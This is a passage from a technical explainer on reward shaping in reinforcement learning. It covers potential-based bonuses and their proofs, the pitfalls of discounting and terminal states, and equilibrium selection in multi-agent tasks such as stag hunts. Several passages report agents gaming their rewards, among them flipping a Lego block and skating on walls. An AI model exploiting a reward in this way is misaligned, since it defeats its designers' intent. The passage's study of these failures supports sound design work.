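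With the task reward alone, the safe lane is worth 0 and the risky lane is worth p, so the team should take the risky lane however small the chance of success. With the bonus, and ignoring discounting, the safe lane is worth 0.3 and the risky lane is worth 1.6p. When p is below 0.3/1.6, or about 0.19, the team's best policy is to take the safe lane and never complete the task.

Longer distances make this worse because the team can be sure of more pushes, each earning the same bonus. On the 20×20 grid, the goal can be 18 cells away. If the safe lane jams halfway, it yields a total reward of 0.9, while a successful gamble yields 2.8, so the team should refuse any gamble with less than a 0.32 chance of success.

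The bonus changes the best policy here only because a failed gamble loses the credit. If the team could always make five pushes in the risky lane and only the sixth might fail, it would earn at least 0.5 there, more than in the safe lane, so it would choose the risky lane at any value of p. A designer can therefore check, for each risky step, whether a failed attempt still earns at least as much as stopping short.

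DeepMind (2020) describes a robot task in which the agent could earn the full reward without finishing the task. The agent had to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of stacking the red block, the agent flipped it over. If the two blocks are the same size, the bottom face is equally high either way. Stacking was harder and earned no extra reward, so flipping was the better policy under this reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes a milder case from the game *Private Eye*, where a learned reward function apparently rewarded the agent for almost catching a suspect. The agent moved back and forth below the suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch the suspect.

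In cooperative tasks, an obvious risk is that an agent's partner won't help. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) includes a task called Box Pushing, in which two agents face two small boxes and a large one. The large box earns the highest reward but moves only if both agents push it at once. In that benchmark, moving the small boxes is also a goal of the task. But suppose a designer wanted only the large box moved, gave a reward of 1 for it, added a bonus of 0.1 for each small box as practice, and left time to move either the large box or both small ones. The small boxes would earn a certain 0.2, so an agent that thought its partner had less than a 20% chance of turning up at the large box would do better to push the small ones.

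Even so, the bonus doesn't change the best joint policy if the large box moves reliably when the partner turns up. The partner does turn up under that policy, so the pair earns 1, which is more than it would get from the small boxes. Partial credit changes the best joint policy only when the risk comes from the environment, as with the sliding box. Risk from the partner's behaviour makes the best joint policy hard to reach but doesn't change what it is.

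### How small is small?

The loops show that what matters is the total bonus a policy can collect, rather than the size of one payment, which is what designers usually compare with the task reward. Let B be the most that any policy could collect in bonuses over a whole episode, discounted in the same way as the return, and suppose no policy's bonuses add up to less than zero. Then the best policy for the shaped reward gives up at most B of task return. If it gave up more, its bonuses could not make up the difference, and the best policy for the task would earn a higher shaped return.

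For the single detour bonus, B is 0.1, and the worst loss was just under that. With a two-step loop in a 50-step episode, the team can collect the 0.1 bonus up to 25 times, so B is 2.5 before discounting. This is more than the task reward of 1, so the bound does not rule out losing the entire task reward. To guarantee a loss of no more than 0.1, the designer would have to cut each bonus to 0.004.

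The bound describes only the worst case. On the 20×20 grid, a Boulder-Push team can collect up to 1.8 in bonuses, which is more than the task reward, but the best policy stays the same because pushing the boulder never conflicts with finishing the task. If a designer can show that earning the bonus never conflicts with finishing the task, the bonus doesn't need to be small. Otherwise, the designer should count how many times an agent could collect it.

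*Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) describes a skating game in which teams earned a reward of 2 for each point scored. To encourage skating on the walls, the developers added a much smaller reward for the ball carrier, which rose with its height on the wall to a maximum of 0.003. The agents learned to maximise this reward and stopped playing the game. If they received it at every step, 667 steps at the top of the wall would earn as much as a point. Whether skating on the wall was the best policy depends on the discount factor. A reward of 0.003 per step forever is worth 0.3 at γ = 0.99, but 3 at γ = 0.999. The paper describes the skating reward as the more immediate one, so the agents may simply have found it first.

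Capping the total bonus is a more dependable safeguard than shrinking each bonus. In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller (1999) evolved programs to play simulated soccer and scored each team on an ordered list: getting near the ball, kicking it, keeping it out of their own half, moving about, scoring, and winning. They scaled the list so that each item outweighed all the earlier ones combined. A player could earn at most a hundredth of a point for kicking, while each goal was worth a full point. Even a player that vibrated against the ball all match would have earned no more than that hundredth for its kicks.

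## Which bonuses provably leave the optimal policy unchanged?

Capping the total bonus limits how much task return the best policy can give up. Bonuses of one particular form cost it nothing, however large they are. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999 for a single learner. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is high for states that look promising. A step from state s to state s′ then earns

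bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the learner's own discount factor. Adding this bonus to any task reward leaves the set of optimal policies exactly as it was. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025), Porteus had established a similar result in 1975 and called it the transformation method.

### The proof

Take an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. Its discounted bonuses are

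(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Multiplying out the brackets gives

−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂) + … + γᵀΦ(s_T)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the two ends remain:

total bonus = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. If the episode never ends, the other term vanishes provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022, *Calculus on MDPs*). If the episode ends, the term vanishes when the final state has a potential of zero. In both cases, the bonus changes every policy's return by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best policy stays the best. *Operator-Theoretic Foundations and Policy Gradient Methods for General MDPs with Unbounded Costs* (2026) extends the theorem to tasks with unbounded costs, if the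 potential meets certain structural conditions.

By the same argument, the bonus leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the optimum on the shaped reward also falls 0.05 short on the task reward.

The cancellation happens within each episode, so it does not depend on how much of the state the agent can see. In the earlier example, the team did not know which of two places held the box, and a plain bonus of 0.1 per push led it to try the farther place first. A potential-based bonus adds the same amount whichever place the team tries first, so it cannot change the order of the search.

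### The loop again

For the reversible box from the previous section, we can replace the bonus of 0.1 per forward push with a potential Φ, which is 0.1 for each cell the box has advanced and zero once the episode is over. If the box started three cells from its goal and is now one push away, Φ = 0.2.

Pulling the box back gives a bonus of 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.101, and pushing it forward again gives 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.098, so the loop loses about 0.004 after discounting. Finishing gives the task reward of 1 and a bonus of 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. The table compares four plans, using two-step loops and γ = 0.99.

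| Plan | Task return | With 0.1 per forward push | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 1 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Loop once, then finish | 0.98 | 1.18 | 0.78 |
| Loop 24 times, finish at step 49 | 0.62 | 2.58 | 0.42 |
| Loop forever | 0 | 4.97 | −0.20 |

The plain bonus reverses the ranking of the plans. The potential-based bonus subtracts 0.2 from each, which keeps their ranking and removes the gain from looping. Klassen fixes the toy bicycle example in the same way. The bonus now subtracts 3 for riding away from the goal and adds 3 for riding towards it, so a round trip again loses 2, as it would with no bonus.

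When the team reaches the goal, the shaping bonus is −0.2, which cancels the bonuses from the earlier pushes. The bonuses therefore add up to zero over a whole episode from the starting position. The team still benefits, because the first push gives it a bonus of 0.099 long before anyone has reached the goal.

To avoid the final penalty, a designer can set the potential to −0.1 for each cell the box still has to travel. This potential is zero at the goal without any special rule, and the last push earns +0.1. However, when the box is three cells away, a step that doesn't move it earns 0.99 × (−0.3) + 0.3 = 0.003. The optimal policy is still unchanged, but this small reward for doing nothing can affect learning.

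### In what sense is this the only safe form?

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other bonus may produce a suboptimal policy "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. Such a bonus can still be harmless in a particular environment.

Jenner and colleagues give a more exact version. They start with a list of possible moves between states and ask which bonuses preserve the optimal policies for every task reward in every environment whose moves are all on the list. They assume that whenever a state has two possible successors, the list allows different actions to lead to them. Under that assumption, the bonuses are exactly those that come from a bounded potential. The 1999 proof required the bonus to be safe under any transition probabilities.

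The published Boulder-Push bonus is not potential-based. Suppose an agent steps away from the box and back, earning no bonus either way. A potential would then have to satisfy γΦ(s′) = Φ(s) on the way out and γΦ(s) = Φ(s′) on the way back. Together these give Φ(s) = γ²Φ(s), which is possible only if Φ(s) is zero. But if all such states have a potential of zero, a push would also have to earn zero, and it earns 0.1.

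The bonus is harmless in Boulder-Push, as the previous section explains, but it could change the optimal policy in other environments. If the box could move backwards, the team would push it back and forth to keep collecting the bonus. If the task were to walk to a corner, the team would delay arriving by up to ten steps to make a push. The potential-based form is therefore the one to use when the designer knows little about the environment, because any other bonus needs a separate argument that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

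### Leaving out the discount factor

Many designers use the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the bonus. This leaves the optimal policy unchanged if the learner does not discount. If it does, the plain difference equals the potential-based bonus plus an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step, which rewards the agent for staying in high-potential states.

At γ = 0.99, the rent, (1 − γ) times the potential, is 0.002 per step for a potential of 0.2 and 1 per step for a potential of 100. Its discounted sum over an endless episode is a weighted average of the potentials the agent visits, so the sums for two policies differ by at most the gap between the highest and lowest potential, which is 0.6 on the 8×8 grid. The policy that is optimal with the rent included can therefore lose at most that much task return.

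In the 20×20 grid, leaving the discount factor out of the shaping bonus can make the team lose the entire task reward. Suppose the box has advanced 17 cells, so Φ = 1.7, and needs one more push. The designer sets the final potential to zero but forgets the discount factor. Finishing then gives a reward of 1 − 1.7 = −0.7, while leaving the box where it is gives 0. With no time limit, the best policy is never to finish. With the discount factor included, each idle step gives −0.017 and idling forever gives a discounted total of −1.7, so the team should finish.

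In Safety-Gymnasium's *Push*, a single robot pushes a box to a goal, and the shaping reward is a plain difference in potential, without γ. The robot earns a reward in proportion to how much closer it has come to the box, and another for how much closer the box has come to the goal. Moving away brings an equal penalty. The documentation calls the multipliers on these two rewards discount factors, but they only set the size of the rewards. The potential is minus the distance, so leaving out γ adds a penalty at each step. At a distance of 3, with a multiplier of 1 and γ = 0.99, that penalty is 0.03. This error is fairly benign, because a small penalty for being far from the goal usually encourages the same behavior as the task.

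MiniHack's *Boxoban* bonus is also an undiscounted difference in potential, where the potential is 0.1 for each boulder on a goal. At γ = 0.99, omitting the discount gives the agent at most 0.003 extra reward per step while the puzzle is unsolved, far less than it loses by delaying a reward of 1. The bonus departs more seriously from the theorem by letting the agent keep its accumulated shaping reward when the episode ends.

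### The last state of an episode

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed how much the potential of the final state matters. Suppose an agent can end the episode in one of two states. The first gives no task reward but has a potential of 1,000; the second gives a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Leaving out the potential of the starting state, which is the same in both cases, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. An agent maximizing shaped reward therefore chooses the first state, despite its lack of task reward, whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

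The final state must have a potential of zero, so that the last step subtracts any credit the agent still has from earlier bonuses. Removing the bonus on the last step is not enough, because the designer could place the same misleading potentials one step earlier. Grześ applies the zero-potential rule to every state in which an episode stops, including one where time runs out. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it. If the learner does not discount rewards, the final states only need to share the same potential, because every policy then receives the same total bonus.

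In *Boxoban*, every solved puzzle ends with four boulders in place, but an unsolved one can end with anywhere from zero to three. Suppose an agent can either safely place three boulders in a way that blocks the fourth, or try a route that solves the puzzle with probability p and otherwise leaves no boulder on a goal. Without discounting, the safe plan has an expected return of 0.3 and the risky one 1.4p, so the safe plan is better when p is below about 0.21. If the last step subtracted the credit for placed boulders, the expected returns would be 0 and p, the same as with the task reward alone. Subtracting the credit therefore fixes the partial-credit problem as well as the loops.

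Some learners treat the time limit as the true end of the episode and count no reward after it. The code must then set the final potential to zero, so a Boulder-Push team that has advanced the box two cells by step 50 loses 0.2. The agents do not observe the step number, so this penalty will look like noise to them.

Other learners treat the cut-off as an interruption and add an estimate of what the agent would have earned afterwards. These learners should keep the ordinary potential, because the learned estimate is already lower by exactly that potential. Keeping the potential while counting no reward after the cut-off is a mistake, because the team then keeps its partial credit.

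### Potentials that change during training

A program that builds a potential from experience will revise it as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if each potential carries the time at which the agent reached the state:

bonus = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in s and s′. The terms cancel as before, so the total is again minus the potential of the first state. The potential does not have to converge. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated the result with random potentials that kept changing throughout training.

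The program therefore has to store the potential it used when the agents entered a state. Suppose they enter a state with a potential of 0.1, and the program raises that potential to 0.3 while they are there. When they leave, the program should subtract 0.1, the amount it added when they entered. If it looks up the current potential instead, it will subtract 0.3. The terms no longer cancel, and the team loses 0.2 for visiting a state that now looks more promising.

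Researchers now rely on this result with neural networks. For example, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites it to explain why its potential can keep improving throughout training.

### The bonus as an initial guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explained how a fixed potential affects learning by comparing two Q-learners. The first receives the bonus and starts with its estimates at zero. The second receives no bonus, but its estimates for every action in state s start at Φ(s).

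Suppose both learners push the box from the first advanced cell to the second, where the potentials are 0.1 and 0.2, and each update fully replaces the old estimate. The first learner's target is the bonus, 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.098, so its estimate rises from 0 to 0.098. The second learner's target is 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198, so its estimate also rises by 0.098, from 0.1 to 0.198. Wiewiora proved by induction that the two learners make the same changes to their estimates if they have the same experiences, whatever the learning rate.

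The second learner's estimates are therefore always higher by Φ(s). That amount is the same for every action in a state, so it does not affect which action looks best or by how much. Most common ways of choosing actions depend only on such differences, and under any of them the two learners behave identically. (With a changing potential the equivalence fails, as Devlin and Kudenko showed, because starting values cannot anticipate later revisions.)

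So a fixed potential acts as a prior. It sets the learner's initial estimate of each state's value, which experience gradually overrides. This is why the optimal policy doesn't change, and also why a poor potential can slow learning. Suppose the team must pull the box back one cell to get it round an obstacle. Pulling it back from the second cell brings a penalty of 0.101, so a learner whose estimates start at zero will avoid this necessary move until it discovers the move's value through random exploration. According to Wiewiora, a learner whose estimates start too low may need time exponential in the size of the task to first reach the goal. Starting too high keeps that time polynomial, at least in a deterministic environment.

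The theorem does not guarantee faster learning, although authors sometimes cite it as if it did. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) describes the guarantee as being about where learning ends up and warns that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. The paper's pilot ran without the shaping, so whether the potentials it takes from a language model help or hinder learning remains an open question.

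Even an ideal potential can fail if it does not suit the learner's starting estimates. Researchers usually treat the optimal value of each state as the ideal potential, because every optimal action then has a shaped reward of zero and every other action has a negative one. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* tested this on a 25×25 grid. A Q-learner whose estimates started at zero learned quickly, but with estimates that started at 1 or −1, it did not settle on a good route within 100,000 steps.

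At 1, the agent keeps switching between actions because every one turns out worse than expected. At −1, it repeats the first mediocre action it tries because almost any action turns out better than expected. Similarly, the reward of 0.003 for leaving the box alone leads a learner that starts at zero to repeat whatever it has just done.

The paper's remedy is to add a constant, chosen to match the starting estimates and the usual reward per step, to every potential except the final one. In a sparse-reward grid, only the matching constant led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. The constant also helped a neural-network learner on Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill and receives a reward of −1 per step.

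On a grid with the same penalty, however, the remedy also rewarded the agent for running out of time. With γ = 0.95 and estimates that start at zero, the recommended constant is −20, so the step that ends an episode earns about 20, whether or not the agent has reached the goal. In some runs, the agent got stuck returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out. Those agents failed to learn the task within the training budget, even though the final potential was zero, as the theorem requires.

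If potentials are positive and finely graded, a step can raise the potential and still receive a negative bonus. This happens when the increase is less than (1 − γ)/γ × Φ(s), which is about 0.005 at Φ(s) = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. A push in Boulder-Push raises the potential by 0.1, so its bonus is never negative, but a robot that slides a heavy box a few millimetres at a time could be penalized for each correct push.

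### Can any bonus be converted into a potential?

Designers often find it easier to state a rule such as "reward pushing to the right" than to assign a number to every state. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to convert any bonus into a potential-based one automatically. The method uses potentials that depend on the action as well as the state, which Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan introduced in 2003. While the agent learns the task, a second learner estimates the long-run total of the designer's bonus with its sign reversed, and these estimates serve as the potential. Once they settle, the potential-based bonus equals the designer's bonus on average.

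Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method on a 20×20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. An agent that received this bonus directly got worse as training went on, because it learned to collect the bonus forever. When the method converted the bonus first, the agent learned considerably faster than with no bonus. The method also performed best of the five tested on a pole-balancing task. They concluded that it left the optimal policy unchanged as long as the potentials started at zero.

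That conclusion was wrong. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, traced the error to one term in the proof. A potential that depends on the action shifts the estimates of different actions by different amounts, so the agent has to add the potential back before comparing them. The 2015 proof added back the initial potential, which was zero, instead of the current one.

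If the converted bonus equals the original on average, the agent is on average maximising the task reward plus the original bonus, which could change the optimal policy just as it could before the conversion.

The 2015 experiments used only helpful bonuses, which hid the flaw. Behboudian and colleagues tested a bad one, giving the agent a bonus of 1 for every move away from the goal on a 2×2 grid. The converted bonus kept the agent from settling on the shortest path, even when they increased exploration. Adding back the current potential restored the optimal policy but removed the benefit of a helpful bonus. With a bonus for moving towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no bonus. The helpful bonus had lowered the potentials of the recommended actions, so adding the latest values back made those actions look worse.

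Later work, such as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), accepts the refutation. Behboudian and colleagues' alternative uses the advice to bias the agent's choice of actions instead of changing the reward, and reduces that bias to zero during training.

### Does the guarantee survive neural networks?

The bonus shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so it preserves the ranking within any set of policies. In particular, the best policy that a given neural network can represent is the same with or without the bonus. This answers the common objection that the theorem concerns optimal policies, which neural networks never find.

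Wiewiora's equivalence is less robust because it assumes a table with a separate entry for each state and action. A network's starting estimates are hard to set exactly, and each update also changes the estimates for other states. With the bonus, the network has to fit the true values minus the potential, which may be easier or harder to learn. Wiewiora thought the bonus might still be useful for agents that have a restricted representation of the state and cannot set the starting values.

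The guarantee might not hold for the many algorithms that learn from their own estimates of future reward instead of complete returns. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* argues that it does hold if those estimates always include the bonus, and its code adds the bonus before the learning algorithm reads the reward. This condition is reasonable, but a changing potential can violate it. If a program stores old steps and reuses them, it may combine a bonus for entering a state, calculated from today's potential, with an estimate learned when the penalty for leaving that state was smaller. Bahrpeyma lists stored experience and reward normalisation among the parts of modern systems that determine whether the guarantee holds.

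Normalising rewards can inadvertently change the optimal policy. Dividing all rewards by the same positive number is safe, as *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes, but subtracting the average reward is not, because it adds a constant to every step and so changes how much an agent gains by ending the episode early. Clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1 is also unsafe. If time runs out on the 20×20 grid when the box has advanced 17 cells, the last step should deduct 1.7 from the team's reward. Clipping limits the deduction to 1, so the team keeps 0.7 for a task it did not finish.

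## What remains of the guarantee when several agents learn at once?

The proof that a potential-based bonus is harmless compares the policies of one learner in a fixed environment. With a second learner, the environment is no longer fixed, because each agent's best policy depends on what the other does. The team may also have several Nash equilibria, some far worse than others. A potential-based bonus leaves all of these equilibria in place, but it can change which one the agents learn.

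### Why the equilibria stay the same

Suppose two agents, A and B, train together, and A receives a potential-based bonus. If B's policy is fixed, B is part of A's environment, and A is a single learner again. The bonuses A collects over an episode cancel as before, leaving −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential, so A's return changes by the same amount whatever A does.

A joint policy is an equilibrium for A if, with B's policy fixed,

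A's return from its current policy ≥ A's return from any other policy

The bonus subtracts Φ(s₀) from both sides of the inequality, so it holds with the bonus exactly when it holds without it. If A earns 1 at the equilibrium and could earn at most 0.4 by changing its policy, a starting potential of 0.2 changes these returns to 0.8 and 0.2, and A still loses at least 0.6 by changing. The same argument applies to B, whatever potential the designer gives it, so the shaped game has exactly the same equilibria as the original.

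In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) published this proof and pointed out that it holds however many of the agents receive a bonus. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) proved the same result independently by a different method. They gave each player its own potential, set to zero in every final state, and showed that shaping lowers each player's equilibrium value in a state by exactly that player's potential there. They also proved a converse like the one for single learners: for any bonus without the potential-based form, there may be an environment and a task reward for which it changes the equilibria.

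### What a team with a common reward keeps

Preserving equilibria is a weaker guarantee than preserving optimal policies, because bad equilibria survive along with good ones. The guarantee is stronger when all agents share the same task reward and the same potential. The shaping bonus then lowers the team's return by Φ(s₀), the potential of the initial state, under every joint policy, so it doesn't change how joint policies rank or which is best.

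When each player has its own potential, the published theorems guarantee only that shaping preserves the equilibria, because they allow players to have different task rewards. Such players may disagree about which joint policy is best, so there is no single optimum to preserve. If the players share a task reward, however, separate potentials preserve the optimal joint policy just as a shared potential does. Each agent's shaped return is the team's task return minus a constant, which may differ between agents, so both agents still rank joint policies by task return.

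Giving each agent its own potential lets a designer suggest roles. In Boulder-Push, each agent's potential could be higher at a different one of the two places behind the box, which would make the agents less likely to head for the same place. The arrangement with the agents swapped would still be an equilibrium, and it would be equally good if both arrangements take the same time to reach.

The drawback is that the agents no longer receive identical rewards, so they can't share a single estimate of the team's return. *Shaping Advice in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2021) trains a separate value estimate for each agent. Its potentials depend on all agents' observations and actions, so the method adds the current potential back when it updates a policy, as action-dependent potentials require.

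### Agents that see only part of the state

The argument holds under partial observation for a team, as it does for a single learner, because the bonuses cancel within each episode whether or not any agent saw the states. *ARMS* (2026) fixes all agents but one in its argument for teams with partial observation.

The designer can calculate the potential from the full state during training, even if the agents never see that state. Devlin and Kudenko suggest defining it on an agent's observations, which also works. Suppose the potential is 0.2 when the box is in view and zero otherwise. With γ = 0.99, an agent receives a shaping reward of −0.2 when it loses sight of the box and 0.198 when it finds the box again. The shaping terms still cancel over the episode.

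Shaping leaves the equilibria intact, but it can still hinder learning by adding noise to the reward signal. Suppose the team's potential rises as either agent approaches the box. On a 20×20 grid, an agent will often earn a bonus because its partner, far outside its 9×9 window, stepped toward the box. The agent cannot distinguish this bonus from a reward for its own last move.

### Which equilibrium do the agents reach?

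In an example game, two agents each choose whether to push a heavy box or a small one. If both push the heavy box, each receives 1. An agent that pushes the heavy box alone receives 0, and one that pushes a small box receives 0.4 whatever its partner does.

| | Partner pushes heavy | Partner pushes small |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pushes heavy | 1 | 0 |
| Agent pushes small | 0.4 | 0.4 |

It is an equilibrium for both agents to push the heavy box. It is also an equilibrium for both to push small boxes, because an agent that switched alone would see its reward drop from 0.4 to 0. If its partner pushes the heavy box with probability p, an agent that pushes it too earns p on average, so the heavy box is the better choice only when p is above 0.4. This condition holds if the partner chooses between the two boxes by tossing a coin, but not if the agents wander at random on a grid, because they then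 rarely get behind the heavy box at the same step.

A bonus b for attempting the heavy box, given whether or not the partner comes, makes the attempt worth p + b and lowers the threshold to 0.4 − b. Once b exceeds 0.4, an agent prefers the heavy box even if its partner never comes, and the poor equilibrium disappears. The best joint policy is unchanged, since each agent now earns 1 + b when both push the heavy box.

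Boulder-Push gives its 0.1 bonus only when both agents push. In the two-box game, a bonus b with the same condition makes the heavy box worth p(1 + b), so the threshold is 0.4/(1 + b). The threshold falls as b grows but never reaches zero, because an agent that pushes alone still gets no reward. The table compares the two kinds of bonus. Its percentages show how often the pair ends up at the heavy box when their starting probabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and each agent then follows the gradient of its own expected reward.

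| Bonus b | Threshold, bonus for any attempt | Pairs reaching the heavy box | Threshold, bonus for joint pushes only | Pairs reaching the heavy box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 68% | 0.40 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 82% | 0.36 | 74% |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 98% | 0.31 | 81% |
| 0.5 | none | 100% | 0.27 | 86% |

So a bonus that changes the game can help where a potential-based bonus cannot. A potential-based bonus preserves every equilibrium, including the undesirable small-box one. But the attempt bonus can lead an agent to waste effort when its partner is missing. With b = 0.5, an agent whose partner has broken down earns 0.5 for pushing the heavy box, which it can't move alone, and only 0.4 for moving a small one, so it keeps pushing the heavy box. If the partner is reliable, the designer can remove the bonus after training, and neither agent has a reason to change its behavior.

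A potential-based bonus can still help by changing what the agents try. Suppose standing behind the heavy box has a potential of 0.3. Ignoring discounting, an agent gains 0.3 on arriving and loses 0.3 when the game ends, so the threshold stays at 0.4. But if a learner's estimates start at zero, they reflect the gain before the loss, so it visits the heavy box more often. Its partner then meets it there more often, and p may rise above 0.4 before the loss offsets the gain in the learner's estimates. Devlin and Kudenko proved that Wiewiora's equivalence also holds for several Q-learners, so the bonus works like optimistic starting estimates. When several agents learn at once, these estimates can affect which policies they settle on, rather than mainly how long learning takes, as with a single learner.

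### The 2011 experiment

Devlin and Kudenko tested this on a small coordination game. The first agent sends the pair either to a safe state, which leads to a reward of 9, or to a risky one. In the risky state, each agent picks one of two actions, and the reward is 10 if the actions match and −10 if they don't. The three equilibria are taking the safe reward, matching on the first action, and matching on the second.

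The risky state is worth entering only if the agents match more than 95% of the time, since 10q − 10(1 − q) exceeds 9 only when q is above 0.95. This is hard to achieve while the agents are still exploring. If the second agent picks at random on more than a tenth of its turns, it will mismatch more than 5% of the time, and the first agent does better to stay safe.

The researchers ran Q-learners 100 times with each kind of bonus, for 100,000 episodes per run. One potential increased along the path to a match, and another along the path to a mismatch.

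| Bonus | Where the agents ended up |
|---|---|
| None | Matched in the risky state 72% of the time |
| Potential that favours matching | Matched 100% of the time |
| Potential that favours mismatching | Matched 0% of the time and took the safe reward |
| Plain rewards for entering states, largest for a mismatch | Learned to mismatch |

The agents did not learn to mismatch under the misleading potential, because mismatching is not an equilibrium and no potential can make it one. However, they missed the better outcome in every run. The potential probably led them to mismatch early on, and they received so many rewards of −10 that the first agent stopped entering the risky state. They settled on the safe reward after 10,000 episodes, while agents with no bonus took 29,000 to settle. A fast and stable learning curve is therefore no evidence that a bonus has helped.

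The plain rewards changed the game itself. The agents received 30 for reaching the mismatch state, which raised its payoff from −10 to 20, compared with 10 for a match. Mismatching therefore became the best choice once they were in the risky state.

This game had only six states and two actions, and the good potential nearly marked the solution. The experiment shows that a potential can decide the outcome, for better or worse, but the jump from 72% to 100% is weak evidence about larger tasks. Devlin and Kudenko also cite an earlier experiment by Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman in which only one agent received a bonus and led its partner to a joint policy with a higher average reward.

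### Why learners settle for less

The two-box game is a version of the stag hunt, a standard game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Researchers use it because learners reliably drift toward the safe option. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) gives an example where hunting stag together earns a reward of 4 and hunting stag alone earns −10. Hunting hare earns 3 if the partner hunts stag and 1 otherwise. By the same calculation as before, hunting stag is worthwhile only if the probability that the partner joins in is above 11/12, or about 0.92. The paper's remedy is to change the rewards to find the better equilibrium, much as the attempt bonus does.

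The outcome that agents settle on depends on the learning rule as well as the reward. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares two rules on the same two-stage stag hunt, with no bonus in either case. Under a standard rule, in which players usually choose their best response but sometimes err, they settle on the hare as the errors become rare. Under a rule designed to favour the outcome that is best for both players, they settle on the stag. A designer whose agents keep settling for the small box could therefore change the algorithm instead of the reward.

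Large language models have the same difficulty. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), pairs of language-model agents trained on a repeated stag hunt ended up hunting hare in 90% of runs, with an average reward of 1.30. When one agent was trained to influence how the other learned, both averaged about 3.96. "Shaping" here refers to this influence, which works through the agent's behaviour instead of an added reward.

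The better equilibrium is more vulnerable to changes in a partner's behaviour. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) trained agents with different degrees of risk aversion on a stag hunt in a 9×9 grid. The most cautious teams settled on the hare, with a return of about 20, while the least cautious hunted the stag and reached about 60. But when the experimenters disturbed the partner's behaviour, the stag hunters lost much of their return and the hare hunters kept most of theirs. A bonus that moves a team from the small boxes to the heavy one also makes each agent depend on its partner.

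### Who should receive the bonus?

In Boulder-Push, the two agents always earn the bonus together, so the designer doesn't have to decide who receives it. In a task where agents can do different things at once, the designer has to choose between rewarding everyone, rewarding the agent that acted, and rewarding each agent according to its contribution.

Suppose the team earns 2 for moving the heavy box, equal to the 1 for each agent in the earlier game, and 0.4 for moving a small box. There are now three agents. A and B are pushing the heavy box, which needs only two agents, and C can either move a small box or join them. The team earns 2.4 if C moves the small box and 2 if C joins A and B, so C should move the small box.

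| What C receives | C moves the small box | C joins the heavy box |
|---|---|---|
| The team's total | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Its own payoff: 1 for helping with the heavy box, 0.4 for a small one | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Its contribution | 0.4 | 0 |

Rewarding the agent that acted leads C to the wrong box, because C earns 1 for help that nobody needs. Individual rewards can also make agents get in each other's way. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, studied robots that each have to reach their own goal on a shared grid. Robots trained only on their own rewards often blocked or ran into one another.

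Song and colleagues' solution mixes each robot's own reward with the best average reward that the others could still obtain after its move. In their example, a robot can approach its goal by going up or right, and either move earns it a reward of −0.070. Going right lets its neighbour approach its own goal, also for −0.070, while going up limits the neighbour to −0.075 at best. With equal weights, going right scores −0.070 and going up −0.0725, so the robot goes right. They use the best reward the others could get because the reward the others actually get depends on their own choices, which would make the signal unstable. The bonus isn't potential-based, so the equilibrium theorems don't cover it.

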